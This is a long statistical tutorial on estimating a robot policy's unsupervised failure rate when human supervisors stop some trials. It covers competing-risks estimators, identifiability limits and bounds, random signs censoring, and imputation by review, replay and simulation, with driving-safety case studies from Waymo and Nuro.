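| 9 | 65% | 0 | 5/65 | 15% | 25% |

By minute 10, 15% of trials have failed and the supervisor has stopped 25%. These figures are simple counts from the log. The method becomes useful when some trials end for reasons unrelated to the robot's behaviour. Suppose flat batteries, not the supervisor, ended five of the ten trials recorded as stopped at minute 3. The analyst treats those five trials as right-censored, which raises the estimated share still running after minute 3 from 85% to 90%. The failures at minute 5 then add 90% × 5/85, or 5.3 percentage points instead of 5. By minute 10, the estimates are 15.6% failed, 20.9% stopped and 63.5% finished.

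### Why Kaplan–Meier gives 17% and Aalen–Johansen 15%

Aalen–Johansen and Kaplan–Meier use the same failure hazards but multiply them by different shares of trials. At minute 8 the hazard is 5/70. Aalen–Johansen multiplies it by the 70% of trials still running, which adds 5 percentage points to the estimated probability of failure. Kaplan–Meier multiplies it by 89.4%, its estimate of the share that would have reached minute 8 without failing if nobody had stopped any, which adds 6.4 points. Aalen–Johansen counts a stopped trial as one that will never fail, while Kaplan–Meier gives its weight to the trials still running.

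The 15% therefore estimates the supervised failure rate, and the 17.0% estimates θ if censoring is independent. *Competing Risks*, a set of lecture notes by Rodríguez (2001), calls these the crude and net probabilities. Confusing the two leads to impossible totals. A Kaplan–Meier curve for stops, with failures treated as censored, gives 27.7% by minute 10. Adding the 17.0% for failures makes 44.7%, but only 40% of the trials ended early. The two shouldn't be added because each curve describes a situation in which the other kind of event never happens.

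The 17.0% overstates failures under supervision by two percentage points, but it underestimates θ when the supervisor is vigilant. *Tests for Random Signs Censoring in Competing Risks* (Woolley, 2017) describes the same kind of underestimate among patients waiting for a liver. The sickest patients tend to receive transplants, so an analysis that treats a transplant as ordinary censoring underestimates the probability of death without one.

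### A nervous supervisor can make a policy look safer

Labs often want to know which factors make failure more likely, such as poor lighting or a heavy object. In 1999 Jason Fine and Robert Gray proposed a regression model that relates such factors directly to the cumulative incidence. It keeps a trial that had the competing event in the risk set, the group of trials that the calculation treats as still able to fail. At minute 5 that group contains the 85 running trials and the ten that the supervisor has already stopped, so the hazard is 5/95. At minute 8 it is 5/90. The share without a failure is then

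95/100 × 90/95 × 85/90 = 85%

which gives the 15% again. A stopped trial cannot really fail, so this "subdistribution hazard" is a mathematical device, the same one that *PhAIL* used when it gave stopped attempts an infinite completion time. In the Fine–Gray model, each factor multiplies the subdistribution hazard by a fixed amount. A multiplier below one means fewer failures by any given time.

The multiplier also reflects how the factor affects the supervisor. Suppose a more nervous supervisor watches another 100 trials of the same policy:

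| | First supervisor | Nervous supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at minute 2 | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Stops at minute 3 | 10 of 95 | 27 of 95 |
| Failures at minute 5 | 5 of 85 | 4 of 68 |
| Stops at minute 6 | 10 of 80 | 8 of 64 |
| Failures at minute 8 | 5 of 70 | 4 of 56 |
| Stops at minute 9 | 5 of 65 | 4 of 52 |
| Total failures | 15 | 13 |

Both columns have the same failure hazard at every minute and differ only in the stop hazard at minute 3. Yet failures drop from 15% to 13%, and a Fine–Gray model would estimate a multiplier of about 0.86 for the nervous supervisor. That correctly describes the supervised trials, since fewer of them failed, but it doesn't mean the policy behaved better.

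The mistake is easier to make when the factor isn't a person. If dim lighting makes every supervisor nervous enough to stop more trials, it will appear in the model as a factor that reduces failures, and this could happen even if the policy were worse in the dark. Suppose supervisors stopped 45 trials at minute 3, leaving only 50 to continue. If four of those failed at minute 5, the hazard would be 8%, up from 5.9%, even though the log would have four failures instead of five.

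A safer approach is to fit one regression to the failure hazard and another to the stop hazard. This needs no special software. Rodríguez shows that the likelihood splits into one part for each kind of event, and that each part is the likelihood an analyst would get by treating the other events as censored. For the two supervisors in the table, the regressions would correctly show a large difference in the stop hazard and none in the failure hazard.

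The regression is right in this example only because the nervous supervisor's extra stops didn't change the mix of trials that remained. If a supervisor stopped the more dangerous trials, the failure hazard among the rest would fall, and the regression would again credit the policy with the supervisor's work. Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* gives a medical example. A death from heart disease is informative about the person's risk of cancer if the two diseases share risk factors that the regression leaves out.

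### Two models that produce the same log

Rodríguez illustrates the limits of such data with women who use an intrauterine device. They may stop because they become pregnant, because the device is expelled, or because a doctor removes it. Researchers can find out which women are more likely to expel the device, but not whether those women are also at high risk of pregnancy while using it. To estimate how long women would keep the device if expulsion never happened, researchers have to assume that the risks are independent. Similarly, a robot lab can find out which starting positions lead to more failures or more stops, but it can't tell from the times and types of event whether the stopped trials were about to fail.

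Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that for any pattern of event times and types, there is a model with independent failure and stop times that reproduces the pattern exactly. The model uses the observed failure hazard as the hazard of *T* and the observed stop hazard as the hazard of *C*, and draws the two times independently. David Cox had noted this nonidentifiability for two causes in 1959.

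The log in the running example could come from a policy that fails with probability 5% at minute 2, 5.9% at minute 5 and 7.1% at minute 8. The supervisor ignores the robot and stops the trial with probability 10.5% at minute 3, 12.5% at minute 6 and 7.7% at minute 9. Each probability applies to trials still running at that minute. On average, 100 such trials produce five failures at minute 2, ten stops at minute 3, and so on through the log. About two of the 25 stopped trials would have failed. A vigilant supervisor could produce the same log by stopping 15 trials that were heading for failure and 10 that were not.

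Tsiatis's theorem shows that some model that assumes independence always fits the data, so a good fit doesn't support the assumption. Tsiatis was addressing researchers who had assumed independence and taken their model's good fit as support for it.

His example uses two times that are each exponentially distributed, with a third parameter, δ, that connects them:

P(*T* > *t* and *C* > *c*) = exp(−λ*t* − μ*c* − δ*tc*)

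When δ is zero, the two times are independent. Setting *c* to zero gives the distribution of the failure time alone, P(*T* > *t*) = exp(−λ*t*), so the true failure probability depends only on λ. The log can show only the cause-specific hazards, which at time *t* are λ + δ*t* for failures and μ + δ*t* for stops.

Volf, in *On competing risks and problem of identification*, writes out the independent model with the same hazards:

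P(*T* > *t*) = exp(−λ*t* − δ*t*²/2) and P(*C* > *c*) = exp(−μ*c* − δ*c*²/2)

The product of the two at the same time *t* is exp(−λ*t* − μ*t* − δ*t*²), which is also the probability that a trial is still running at *t* in the dependent model. The hazards and the share of trials still running are the same in both models at every moment, so the models predict identical data.

The two models give different values of θ. With λ = 0.1, μ = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, and time in minutes, both predict that by minute 10 the policy has failed in 36.8% of trials, the supervisor has stopped 62.5%, and 0.7% are still running. But θ is 63.2% in the dependent model and 86.5% in the independent one. Assuming independence overstates θ here because, when δ is positive, the trials stopped early tend to be the ones that would have lasted longest. With a vigilant supervisor, assuming independence would understate θ.

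Fitting a more elaborate formula does not solve this problem. An analyst who fits the dependent model will get an estimate of δ, perhaps with a narrow interval, and may report it as the strength of the connection between failures and stops. But in the independent model, the same number measures how quickly the two hazards rise during a trial.

In *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, Heckman and Honoré (1989) established conditions under which data on other factors overturn the result, for example in models where each factor multiplies the hazard by a fixed amount. A related proposal relies on a factor that affects only one of the two times. Rodríguez objects that nobody can check that the factor has no effect on the other time.

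A robot lab can assign remote supervisors to trials at random, which comes close to guaranteeing that the choice of supervisor is unrelated to when the policy would fail. Each supervisor's log then gives a separate range for the same θ. A patient supervisor's log with 20 failures and 10 stops in 100 trials would place θ between 20% and 30%, apart from sampling error, which is much narrower than 15% to 40%.

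### Peterson's bounds over time

The range from 15% to 40% comes from bounds that Arthur Peterson published in 1976, evaluated at the last time point. At any time, the share of trials that would have failed by then without a supervisor is at least the share that have failed and at most the share that have failed or been stopped.

*A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1997) tightened the upper bound for events that fall at distinct times, such as whole minutes. A trial that the supervisor stopped at minute 6 had not failed by then, so it can raise the upper bound only after minute 6.

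| By minute | Lowest possible failure rate | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 10% | 20% |
| 9 | 15% | 35% |
| 10 | 15% | 40% |

The range widens over time as stops accumulate, so a lab whose robot needs only six minutes for its real task has a range of 10 points instead of 25.

Not every curve between the bounds is possible, because a failure cannot be undone. If all ten trials stopped at minute 3 would have failed by minute 6, the true failure rate at minute 6 is 20%. The five failures at minute 8 then raise it to at least 25%, although the table's range at minute 9 includes 15%. The gap between the true curve and the lower bound can never shrink, a restriction that Bedford and Meilijson credit to the statistician Martin Crowder.

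The restriction matters most to a lab that wants a constant failure rate per hour. In the running example, the policy failed 1.11 times an hour and the supervisor stopped it 1.85 times an hour. Bedford and Meilijson show that if both observed rates are constant, and the policy would also fail at a constant rate if left alone, that rate could be anything from 1.11 up to, but not including, 2.96, the sum of the two observed rates. It cannot be lower than 1.11 because the true rate at the very start of a trial must be at least the observed one, and a constant rate cannot fall later.

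Assuming independence also gives the bottom of that range. Lindqvist (2006) points out in *Competing Risks* that independence gives the most optimistic failure rate that fits the data. The constant-hazard model's figure of 1.11 failures an hour is therefore a best case, although the usual software output doesn't show this.

### Parts that engineers replace before they break

Some statisticians have concluded from Tsiatis's theorem that nobody should try to estimate unseen failure times. Lindqvist reports that Prentice and colleagues took this view in 1978 and recommended working only with cause-specific hazards. He replies that engineers often know something about how failures and interventions arise, and that it makes good sense to use that knowledge.

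The closest engineering precedent is preventive maintenance. When a crew replaces a worn pump before it breaks, nobody learns when it would have broken. According to Bunea (2003), in *Mathematical Models for Reliability Data*, the crew wants to avoid breakdowns, which are expensive, without wasting too much of a part's useful life. An ideal crew would therefore replace a part only if it was about to fail.

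Reliability databases have nevertheless often treated maintenance and breakdowns as independent. This implies that the rate of breakdowns would stay the same if the crew stopped doing maintenance, which Lindqvist calls "completely unreasonable". Bunea uses independence as the most pessimistic assumption about how well the existing maintenance works. For a robot, the same assumption is pessimistic about how well the supervisor prevents failures, and therefore optimistic about how well the policy would do without supervision.

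In 1993, Roger Cooke proposed an alternative called random signs censoring. Suppose a part gives a warning before it fails, such as a noise or a leak. If the crew notices, it replaces the part; otherwise the part breaks. Cooke assumed that the chance of noticing does not depend on when the part would fail. The time of replacement can depend on that failure time, so the assumption still holds if a crew that notices the warning always replaces the part a week before it would break.

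The parts that do break are then a representative sample of all the parts. In symbols, with *T* as the time of breakdown and *C* as the time of replacement,

P(*T* ≤ *t* | *T* < *C*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*)

If a third of the observed breakdowns happened within a year, a third of all parts would have broken within a year without maintenance. The analyst can estimate the distribution of breakdown times from the observed breakdowns alone.

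Under random signs, each replacement comes before the breakdown it prevents, and the prevented breakdowns have the same distribution of times as the observed ones. Replacements should therefore tend to come earlier than observed breakdowns. At every moment, the share of all replacements that have already happened must exceed the share of all observed breakdowns that have already happened. Engineers can check this condition in their data. By Cooke's theorem, as stated in *Modeling of Dependence Between Critical Failure and Preventive Maintenance* (Lindqvist, Langseth and Støve, 2003), a random signs model can reproduce the data if and only if the condition holds.

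Lindqvist and Langseth (2004), in *Statistical Modelling and Inference for Component Failure Times Under Preventive Maintenance*, checked this condition on data from aircraft radios. An airline removed 325 radios that seemed to have failed. The maintenance centre confirmed 218 failures and found that the other 107 radios worked properly. Another 44 radios were still in use when observation ended. The unconfirmed removals, which resemble precautionary stops, came earlier than the confirmed failures, as the condition requires.

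Data that violate the condition count against the random signs assumption, while data that satisfy it show only that a random signs model could have produced them. By Tsiatis's theorem, an independent model could have produced them too, so Woolley's description of random signs as verifiable from the observed data is too strong. Lindqvist and colleagues tested the radio data against a simple independent model, with constant hazards for both kinds of removal, and could not reject it either (*p* ≈ 0.15). The check can also be nearly worthless when there are few events. Bunea describes data on pressure relief valves at a Swedish nuclear station that appeared to satisfy the condition, but one of the two groups contained only four events.

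Lindqvist and colleagues extended random signs into a "repair alert" model, which also describes how long the crew waits. If a part would fail at time *x* and the crew replaces it first, the chance that the replacement has happened by time *z* is (*z*/*x*)^β in the simplest version. A β of 1 means the crew is equally likely to act at any time before the failure, and a larger β means it tends to wait until the failure is close. Lindqvist and Langseth's first estimates of β were about 5 for the radios and 0.7 for a mechanical component from an offshore database. These values put the average removal at 83% and 41% of the mean time to failure, respectively. In robot trials, a supervisor who tends to intervene early would have a lower β than one who waits.

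(The model does not suit every crew. *The alert-delay competing risks model for maintenance analysis* offers another, which fits some maintenance data that the repair alert model could not.)

### Random signs in a ten-minute trial

Supervisors react to warnings, such as a cup slipping in the gripper before it falls or an arm drifting before it strikes. The random signs assumption can hold even if a supervisor misses some of these warnings, as long as the chance of missing one is the same at minute 2 as at minute 8. A constant chance is doubtful if supervisors need a minute to settle in or lose concentration towards the end.

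In the running example, five trials failed at minute 2 and the supervisor had not stopped any by then, which violates Cooke's condition. With so few failures, the violation could be due to chance. A supervisor who catches a quarter of would-be failures has a 24% chance of missing five in a row (0.75⁵). The same pattern in a log ten times as long would be strong evidence against random signs.

A bigger difficulty is that most parts wear out eventually, whereas most robot trials would never fail. If the assumption covers all the trials, the supervisor must be just as likely to stop a trial that would have succeeded as one that would have failed. θ is then 20%, the same as if the stopped trials were dropped, but a competent supervisor would be more likely to stop the trials that were going to fail.

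A more plausible version would apply only to would-be failures, since only they give a true warning. The observed failures would then show when would-be failures tend to happen, but not how many there are, because the stopped trials would still be an unknown mixture of prevented failures and false alarms. Maintenance engineers can often manage with the timing alone, because they assume every part will eventually fail.

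The analyst could instead treat the 60 trials that ran the full 10 minutes as unfinished lifetimes, as Lindqvist and Langseth did with the 44 radios still in use. The estimate then depends on how those trials would have ended after minute 10. If the supervisor would never have stopped any of them, θ is again 20%. Lindqvist and Langseth's method in effect divides the unfinished cases between failures and interventions in the observed ratio, here 15 to 25, so 22.5 of the 60 trials would eventually have failed before anyone stopped them. Adding the 15 observed failures gives 37.5, and θ would be 15 out of 37.5, or 40%. The assumption about unfinished cases makes little difference when they are 44 of 369 radios, but when they are 60 of 100 trials it moves the estimate from 20% to 40%, the top of Peterson's range.

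Random signs is therefore better suited to robots that work until something goes wrong, such as one that sorts parcels for a whole shift. Nearly every run would end in a failure or a stop if the lab let it go on long enough. The lab would still have to argue, from what it knows about its supervisors, that they notice early trouble as reliably as late trouble.

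## Impute what would have happened after the stop

Every estimate of θ contains an assumption about *q*, the share of stopped trials that would have failed. Counting stops as successes sets *q* to 0, counting them as failures sets it to 1, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate implied about 0.08. Imputation makes the assumption explicit, because the analyst fills in each unseen outcome with a value or probability drawn from a stated model. In the running example, 15% of the trials failed and the supervisor stopped 25%, so

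θ = 15% + 25% × *q*

If *q* is 0.4, 10 of the 25 stopped trials would have failed, and θ is 25%. Each 0.1 increase in *q* raises θ by 2.5 percentage points.

The log's totals aren't enough to estimate *q*, so the estimate requires other evidence. Reviewers can watch the recordings and judge what was about to happen. A statistical model can predict the outcome from similar trials that the supervisor let run. The lab can also rebuild the scene, physically or in a simulator, and let the policy continue.

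### Check the reviewers against known outcomes

Review usually takes the fewest resources. Reviewers watch each recording up to the stop and predict whether the policy would have failed. They shouldn't assume the supervisor was right to step in. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with operating robots remotely supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to intervene when the robot's progress stalled, and their chosen action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A robot whose next move is worse than a person's may still finish the job, so a takeover by itself is weak evidence that the robot would have failed.

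Reviewers make mistakes too, but a lab can measure how often. It cuts some recordings of failed and finished trials short, mixes them with the stopped ones and asks for a prediction on each. Suppose the reviewers predict failure for 80% of the trials that did fail and 40% of those that did not. If they also predict failure for 14 of the 25 stopped trials, or 56%, then

56% = 80% × *q* + 40% × (1 − *q*)

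which gives a *q* of 0.4. Taking the reviewers at their word would have given 0.56, and a θ of 29% instead of 25%.

The correction assumes that the reviewers are as accurate on stopped trials as on the others. This assumption is doubtful, because the failures nobody stopped may be the ones that gave little warning. The running example also has only 15 failed trials to test the reviewers on, so the 80% would be a rough estimate.

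### Predict from the trials that ran on

A model fitted to the trials that continued can estimate each stopped trial's probability of failure. In the earlier weighting example, all 20 trials stopped at minutes 3 and 6 were "near" trials, in which the arm's route passed close to the mannequin. Of the 25 near trials that continued past minute 3, five failed at minute 5. Half of those that continued past minute 6 failed at minute 8. A near trial stopped at minute 3 would therefore have had a 20/25 × 1/2, or 40%, chance of finishing without failing, and a 60% chance of failing. One stopped at minute 6 would have had a 50% chance of failing. No trial failed after minute 9, so the last five stopped trials are given a failure probability of zero.

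These probabilities add up to 11 failures (6 + 5 + 0), so *q* is 0.44. The weighted estimate implied the same number. Both methods rely on the near trials that continued, and both miss any danger that only the supervisor could see or hear. Unlike the weighted estimate, the model shows where the expected failures are, so an analyst can study them separately.

### Replay the stopped trials

To replay a stopped trial, the lab puts the arm and the objects back where they were just before the stop, restores whatever the policy keeps in memory and lets the policy continue with nobody intervening. Stand-in objects, such as a weighted plastic cup instead of a glass one, make this safer.

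Suppose the lab picks ten of the 25 stopped trials at random, replays each once and sees four failures. The estimate of *q* is 0.4, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.74. The chance of four or more failures in ten replays if *q* were 0.12, and of four or fewer if it were 0.74, is about 2.5% in each case. That range for *q* puts θ between about 18% and 33%, before allowing for the sampling error in the original 100 trials.

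Even this small experiment considerably narrows the original range of 15% to 40%. Replaying all 25 trials and seeing ten failures would narrow it further, to between 20% and 30%. Replaying the same trial several times is also useful if the policy behaves differently from run to run, but ten replays of one stop provide little information about the other 24.

Random choice matters because the easiest scenes to rebuild are likely to be those where little was happening. If an arm was standing still beside an upright cup, a technician can restore the scene in a minute. A cup slipping out of a moving gripper is much harder to restore, and leaving out such trials would make *q* too low. The lab could draw four trials at random from those stopped at minute 3, four from minute 6 and two from minute 9, which keeps the stop times in proportion.

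The replay can also differ from the original in ways that change the outcome:

- **Motion.** An arm that starts from rest may miss a collision that its original momentum would have caused.
- **Objects.** Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, ran the same policies in simulation and on a real arm. The real arm did badly at putting objects in a bin, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. A stand-in cup of the wrong weight could cause the same trouble.
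- **People.** A mannequin neither pulls its hand away nor reaches for the cup.
- **Time.** A trial stopped at minute 9 had one minute left, so its replay should last one minute.

The lab can check its replays by running some from trials whose endings are known. If it restarts the five trials that failed at minute 8 from their state at minute 6 and all five succeed, the replays are probably leaving out something that affects the outcome.

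### Fill in the missing outcomes more than once

If the lab accepts each of the ten replays as the outcome of its trial, it has 19 failures, 66 trials without failure and 15 stopped trials whose outcomes are still unknown. Filling in each of the 15 with a single best guess makes the result look more certain than it is. Multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin set out in a 1987 book, avoids this by filling them in several times and measuring how much the result varies.

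1. Draw a plausible value of *q*. After four failures in ten replays, a common choice is to draw it from a beta distribution with parameters 4.5 and 6.5, which is centred near 0.41.
2. For each of the 15 trials, draw a failure with that probability. This completes the data set.
3. Calculate θ and its standard error as if all 100 outcomes were real.
4. Repeat the first three steps, with a new value of *q* each time.
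5. Combine the results.

Five rounds might look like this:

| Data set | *q* drawn | Failures drawn among the 15 | Total failures | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 6 | 25 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 3 | 22 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 9 | 28 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 4 | 23 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 8 | 27 | 27% |

Rubin's rules give the combined estimate and its margin of error. The estimate is the average of the five, 25%. Its variance, *V*, has two parts. *W* is the average squared standard error within the completed data sets, and *B* is the variance of the five estimates around their average. With *M* data sets,

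*V* = *W* + (1 + 1/*M*) × *B*

Here *W* is 18.7 and *B* is 6.5, both in squared percentage points, so *V* is 18.7 + 1.2 × 6.5 = 26.5. The standard error is the square root of *V*, 5.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 35%. The factor 1 + 1/*M* allows for having drawn only a few data sets. In practice an analyst would draw 50 or more, since this takes almost no extra computation and makes the result more stable.

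The lab could instead use a single best guess and count six of the 15 as failures, because 40% of 15 is six. This also gives a failure rate of 25%, but the ordinary interval for 25 failures in 100 trials, 16.5% to 33.5%, is too narrow because it treats the six imputed failures as observed.

The gap between the two intervals is much larger in a bigger log. With 1,000 trials, 250 stops and still only ten replays, the single guess would give an interval of 22.3% to 27.7%, while an interval that includes the uncertainty about *q* would run from about 17% to 33%. The first interval is too narrow because the lab would be treating 240 outcomes, filled in from ten replays, as if it had observed them. Drawing those outcomes at random but keeping *q* fixed at 0.4 hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty is about *q*.

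Filling in the most likely outcome for each trial is even worse. When *q* is 0.4, every trial is more likely to succeed than fail, so the lab would fill in 15 successes and get a θ of 19%.

For one overall failure rate, a formula for the variance of 15% + 25% × *q* gives nearly the same interval as multiple imputation with less work. Multiple imputation is more useful when the lab wants to run several analyses on the completed data, such as failure rates by object or by starting position. Its interval covers the uncertainty within the chosen model but not the chance that the model is wrong, so the lab also needs to test separately how far *q* would have to move to change a decision.

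### Continue the trial in a simulator

A simulator can continue a stopped trial thousands of times without breaking anything. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study alarms that warn of robot failures. All their trials ran in simulation, so they could save the complete state of the robot and the policy every few steps, restore it later and let the policy continue. They ran 128,340 continuations this way.

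They first checked that a restored trial matched the original. All 3,000 test replays reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly, but a stricter test found that in some trials with artificial camera noise, the restored policy received different images than it had originally. They corrected this and reran the affected trials. A robot lab that simulates from a physical log can't expect an exact match, because the log rarely records things like friction or how firmly the gripper held the cup.

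They also tested the effect of the clock. A continuation normally had only the time left in the original trial. When they gave it a fresh allowance instead, the length of a typical successful trial, their conclusion about whether the trial had ever been recoverable changed in 29 of 55 failures. (They ran this test before correcting the camera fault, so they treat it only as a measure of sensitivity.)

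Most states got only four continuations at first. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used a beta distribution like the one above, but took its lower quartile as the probability of success, so two successes in four counted as about 35% rather than 50%. This is sensible when the aim is to avoid calling a hopeless state recoverable. A lab estimating *q* should use the whole distribution, because the lower quartile would make θ too high.

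When people are in the scene, imputation also requires an assumption about how they would have reacted. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated a car following another that brakes. With the default settings of a standard driver model, the following car kept such a large gap that no collision occurred. Getting realistic gaps required varying the drivers from timid to aggressive. Similarly, a simulated bystander who always withdraws a hand in time would make *q* close to zero, however badly the arm behaved.

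The recording after the stop can help with the simulation. Suppose the supervisor stops the arm and, two seconds later, a colleague reaches across the table for a pen. If the colleague would have reached for it even without the stop, the simulation should include that movement. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) showed how easily a simulation leaves out such events. They tested two world models, neural networks that generate video of what would follow a given action. In one kind of test, a car came out of a side street after the prediction's starting point, and the models had to show the same scene from a vehicle that had accelerated or braked.

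The two models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 when they had only the footage from before the split, on a scale where 0 means the event is missing from the prediction and 1 means it is fully reproduced. Adding the later footage raised the scores to between 0.64 and 0.70. The method suits the first second or so, before other people have time to react to the changed action. Over several minutes of a robot trial, much of what people did after the stop may have been a response to it.

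### Waymo's simulated contacts

The best-known use of this method is from self-driving cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and 65,000 miles without an operator from January 2019 to September 2020. The disengagements included routine ones.

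For each disengagement, Waymo simulated the next few seconds as if the same software had kept driving, starting from the car's recorded position and speed and using the recorded sensor data. It checked whether the simulated car overlapped with any other road user's recorded path. An overlap did not prove that they would have collided, because the other road user had been responding to the operator's driving. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the car behind follows its recorded path and appears to hit it, though a real driver would probably have braked.

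When there was an overlap, Waymo therefore replaced the other road user's recorded path with the output of a behaviour model. In the model, people react when a situation departs from what they expected, braking or swerving after a response time and within human limits. Waymo calibrated the model on recorded human crashes and near-crashes, and had separate versions for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

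The published results used a deterministic version, which produces one response to each situation, so every disengagement was counted as either a contact or no contact. This is much like filling in a single best guess. Suppose that 30% of drivers would have reacted too slowly to avoid the car. If the model's driver reacts in time, the simulation records no contact and the 30% risk is not counted. Ten such disengagements would add no contacts to the total, although three would be expected.

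More than 99.9% of disengagements produced no simulated contact, but 27 did. The cars were also in 20 real contacts. In two of these, the operator had taken over before the impact and the simulation showed that it would have been moderately worse otherwise, so Schwall and colleagues counted them as simulated. This gave 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts:

| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
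| No injury expected (S0) | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury (S1), no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| S1, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| More serious (S2 or S3) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

On the supervised miles alone, including the simulated contacts raises the rate from 3.1 to 7.5 per million miles. Counting only the real contacts would also make being hit from behind look like the main danger, because 14 of the 16 rear-end collisions were real, while 14 of the 15 angled collisions, which are typical of junctions, were simulated. This split makes sense because an operator can often brake for a car that pulls out but can do little when another driver runs into the back of a stationary car.

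The study does not give the number of disengagements, but if 27 were less than 0.1% of them, there must have been more than 27,000. If the simulation missed a contact in just one disengagement per thousand, the true total would be about 27 higher, roughly double the simulated one. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation could overcount or undercount collisions, since some simulated collisions might not have happened and a distracted driver might have caused one that the simulation ruled out. They suggest using probabilities instead of a single response.

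### Fractions of a collision

Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues did this at Nuro in *Fractional Collisions* (2025). Their method starts from a simulated conflict between two road users. It identifies who caused the conflict and who has to respond, then finds the earliest moment the responder could have noticed the danger. From that moment, it simulates many possible responses with different reaction times and braking strengths. It calculates how severe each impact would be and weights the results by how common each response is among human drivers.

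In one example, a cyclist rides out in front of a car. About 20% of drivers would hit the cyclist hard enough to cause injury, 30% would have a milder collision and 50% would avoid it. The event counts as 0.2 of an injury-causing collision and 0.3 of a milder one. Adding these fractions over many events gives the expected number of collisions at each severity. If the probabilities are right, the total is right on average, though it still needs an uncertainty interval.

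To test the method, Roy-Singh and colleagues reconstructed more than 300 real collisions and near-collisions. Their published totals cover 250 of them, from two sources:

| | Real collisions | Fractional collisions | Collisions if nobody reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP2, a study of ordinary drivers (82 scenes) | 17 | 17.15 | 34 |
| Nexar dashboard cameras (168 scenes) | 131 | 78.7 | 141 |

Their main claim, a match within 1%, applies only to the SHRP2 scenes. With so few collisions, chance could easily have moved the real total by two or three, so a match that close is partly luck. The severities fit less well. The method predicted 2.1 collisions in the most serious class, which had none, and 3.2 in the mildest, which had seven. They also picked the SHRP2 scenes to represent the range of human responses, which favours a model of typical drivers.

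For the Nexar scenes, the prediction was 40% too low. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to how the scenes were selected, since 131 of the 168 were known collisions. A model of how drivers in general would have responded must give many of these a collision probability below one, and there were too few near-collisions to make up the difference. A robot lab would have the same problem if it tested a simulator only on failed trials.

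They then applied the method to 250,000 miles of sensor recordings from Nuro's test vehicles, simulating how a version of the driving software would have behaved. The software caused six conflicts that had some risk of collision. Across the six, the expected number of collisions was 0.4 causing injury and 1.7 causing property damage, with none in the most serious class. In one conflict, the car stopped needlessly while turning into traffic, and the probability of an injury-causing collision was 8.5%. Predicting only the most likely outcome would have counted that conflict as no collision.

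The estimate of 2.1 expected collisions may be too high, because when the simulated car leaves the recorded car's path, the recorded traffic keeps moving as if nothing had changed until its modelled reaction begins. Roy-Singh and colleagues accept this overestimate because their main aim is to find faults. They also found that their model overestimated the danger to cyclists, because it let cyclists brake but not swerve slightly.

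They did not use Nuro's own road data to validate the method. Nuro's safety drivers react faster than average, and their takeovers usually prevent the most important part of the scene from happening. Robot labs have the same problem, so they have to test a simulator on trials that ran to the end without intervention.

### How well simulators predict real failures

Newer tests against real outcomes show that simulators often miss failures. One reason, as *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out, is that drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they become collisions, so a world model trained on their recordings learns that dangerous situations end well. The researchers started two existing models, Vista and GEM, from half a second before impact in 100 real accidents. Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%, and in one scene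 Vista made the other vehicle vanish.

A model that the experimenters trained on accident videos as well as ordinary driving generated a collision in 86% of the scenes and in 8% of similar clips that had ended safely, compared with 2% of the safe clips for Vista and GEM. We can estimate how these error rates would affect a robot lab's results with the same calculation that corrected the reviewers. If the true *q* were 0.4, a simulator with Vista's rates would predict failure in 9% × 0.4 + 2% × 0.6, or about 5%, of stopped trials, and the lab would estimate θ at 16% instead of 25%. With the accident-trained model's rates, the estimate would be almost exactly 25%.

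Robot simulators can have the same bias. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), four released world models tended to predict success even for actions that had failed when experimenters carried them out. After extra training on only successful demonstrations, 90% of predictions for failed actions on a real arm still looked like successes. Training on deliberately altered actions that had failed cut this to 33%.

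Other results are more encouraging, but they mostly concern averages. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model predicted the outcomes of 540 real runs by six policies, and its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. The model was given the actions each policy took throughout the run, but a stopped trial has no actions after the stop, so the lab would have to predict those too. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) matched real crash rates for both human-driven and automated cars, while a version with normally distributed behaviour predicted too few crashes. Neither test shows that a simulator can identify which stops prevented a failure. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven world models, and even the one that best tracked success rates was poor at showing the stage at which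 policies fail.

Simulators can also underestimate a policy's success rate. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes successfully in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones. The simulator still ranked the policies on that task correctly, which is enough to choose between them but not to estimate θ.

The most useful evidence for imputation comes from paired trials, where the same policy starts from the same layout in simulation and in reality. Hickok ran five policies on 45 layouts each, for 225 pairs. The simulator ranked the policies correctly but overstated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. In that setup, a simulated failure was strong evidence of a real one, since the real trial also failed in 89 of 99 cases. A simulated success was much less reliable, since the real trial still failed in 57 of 126 cases.

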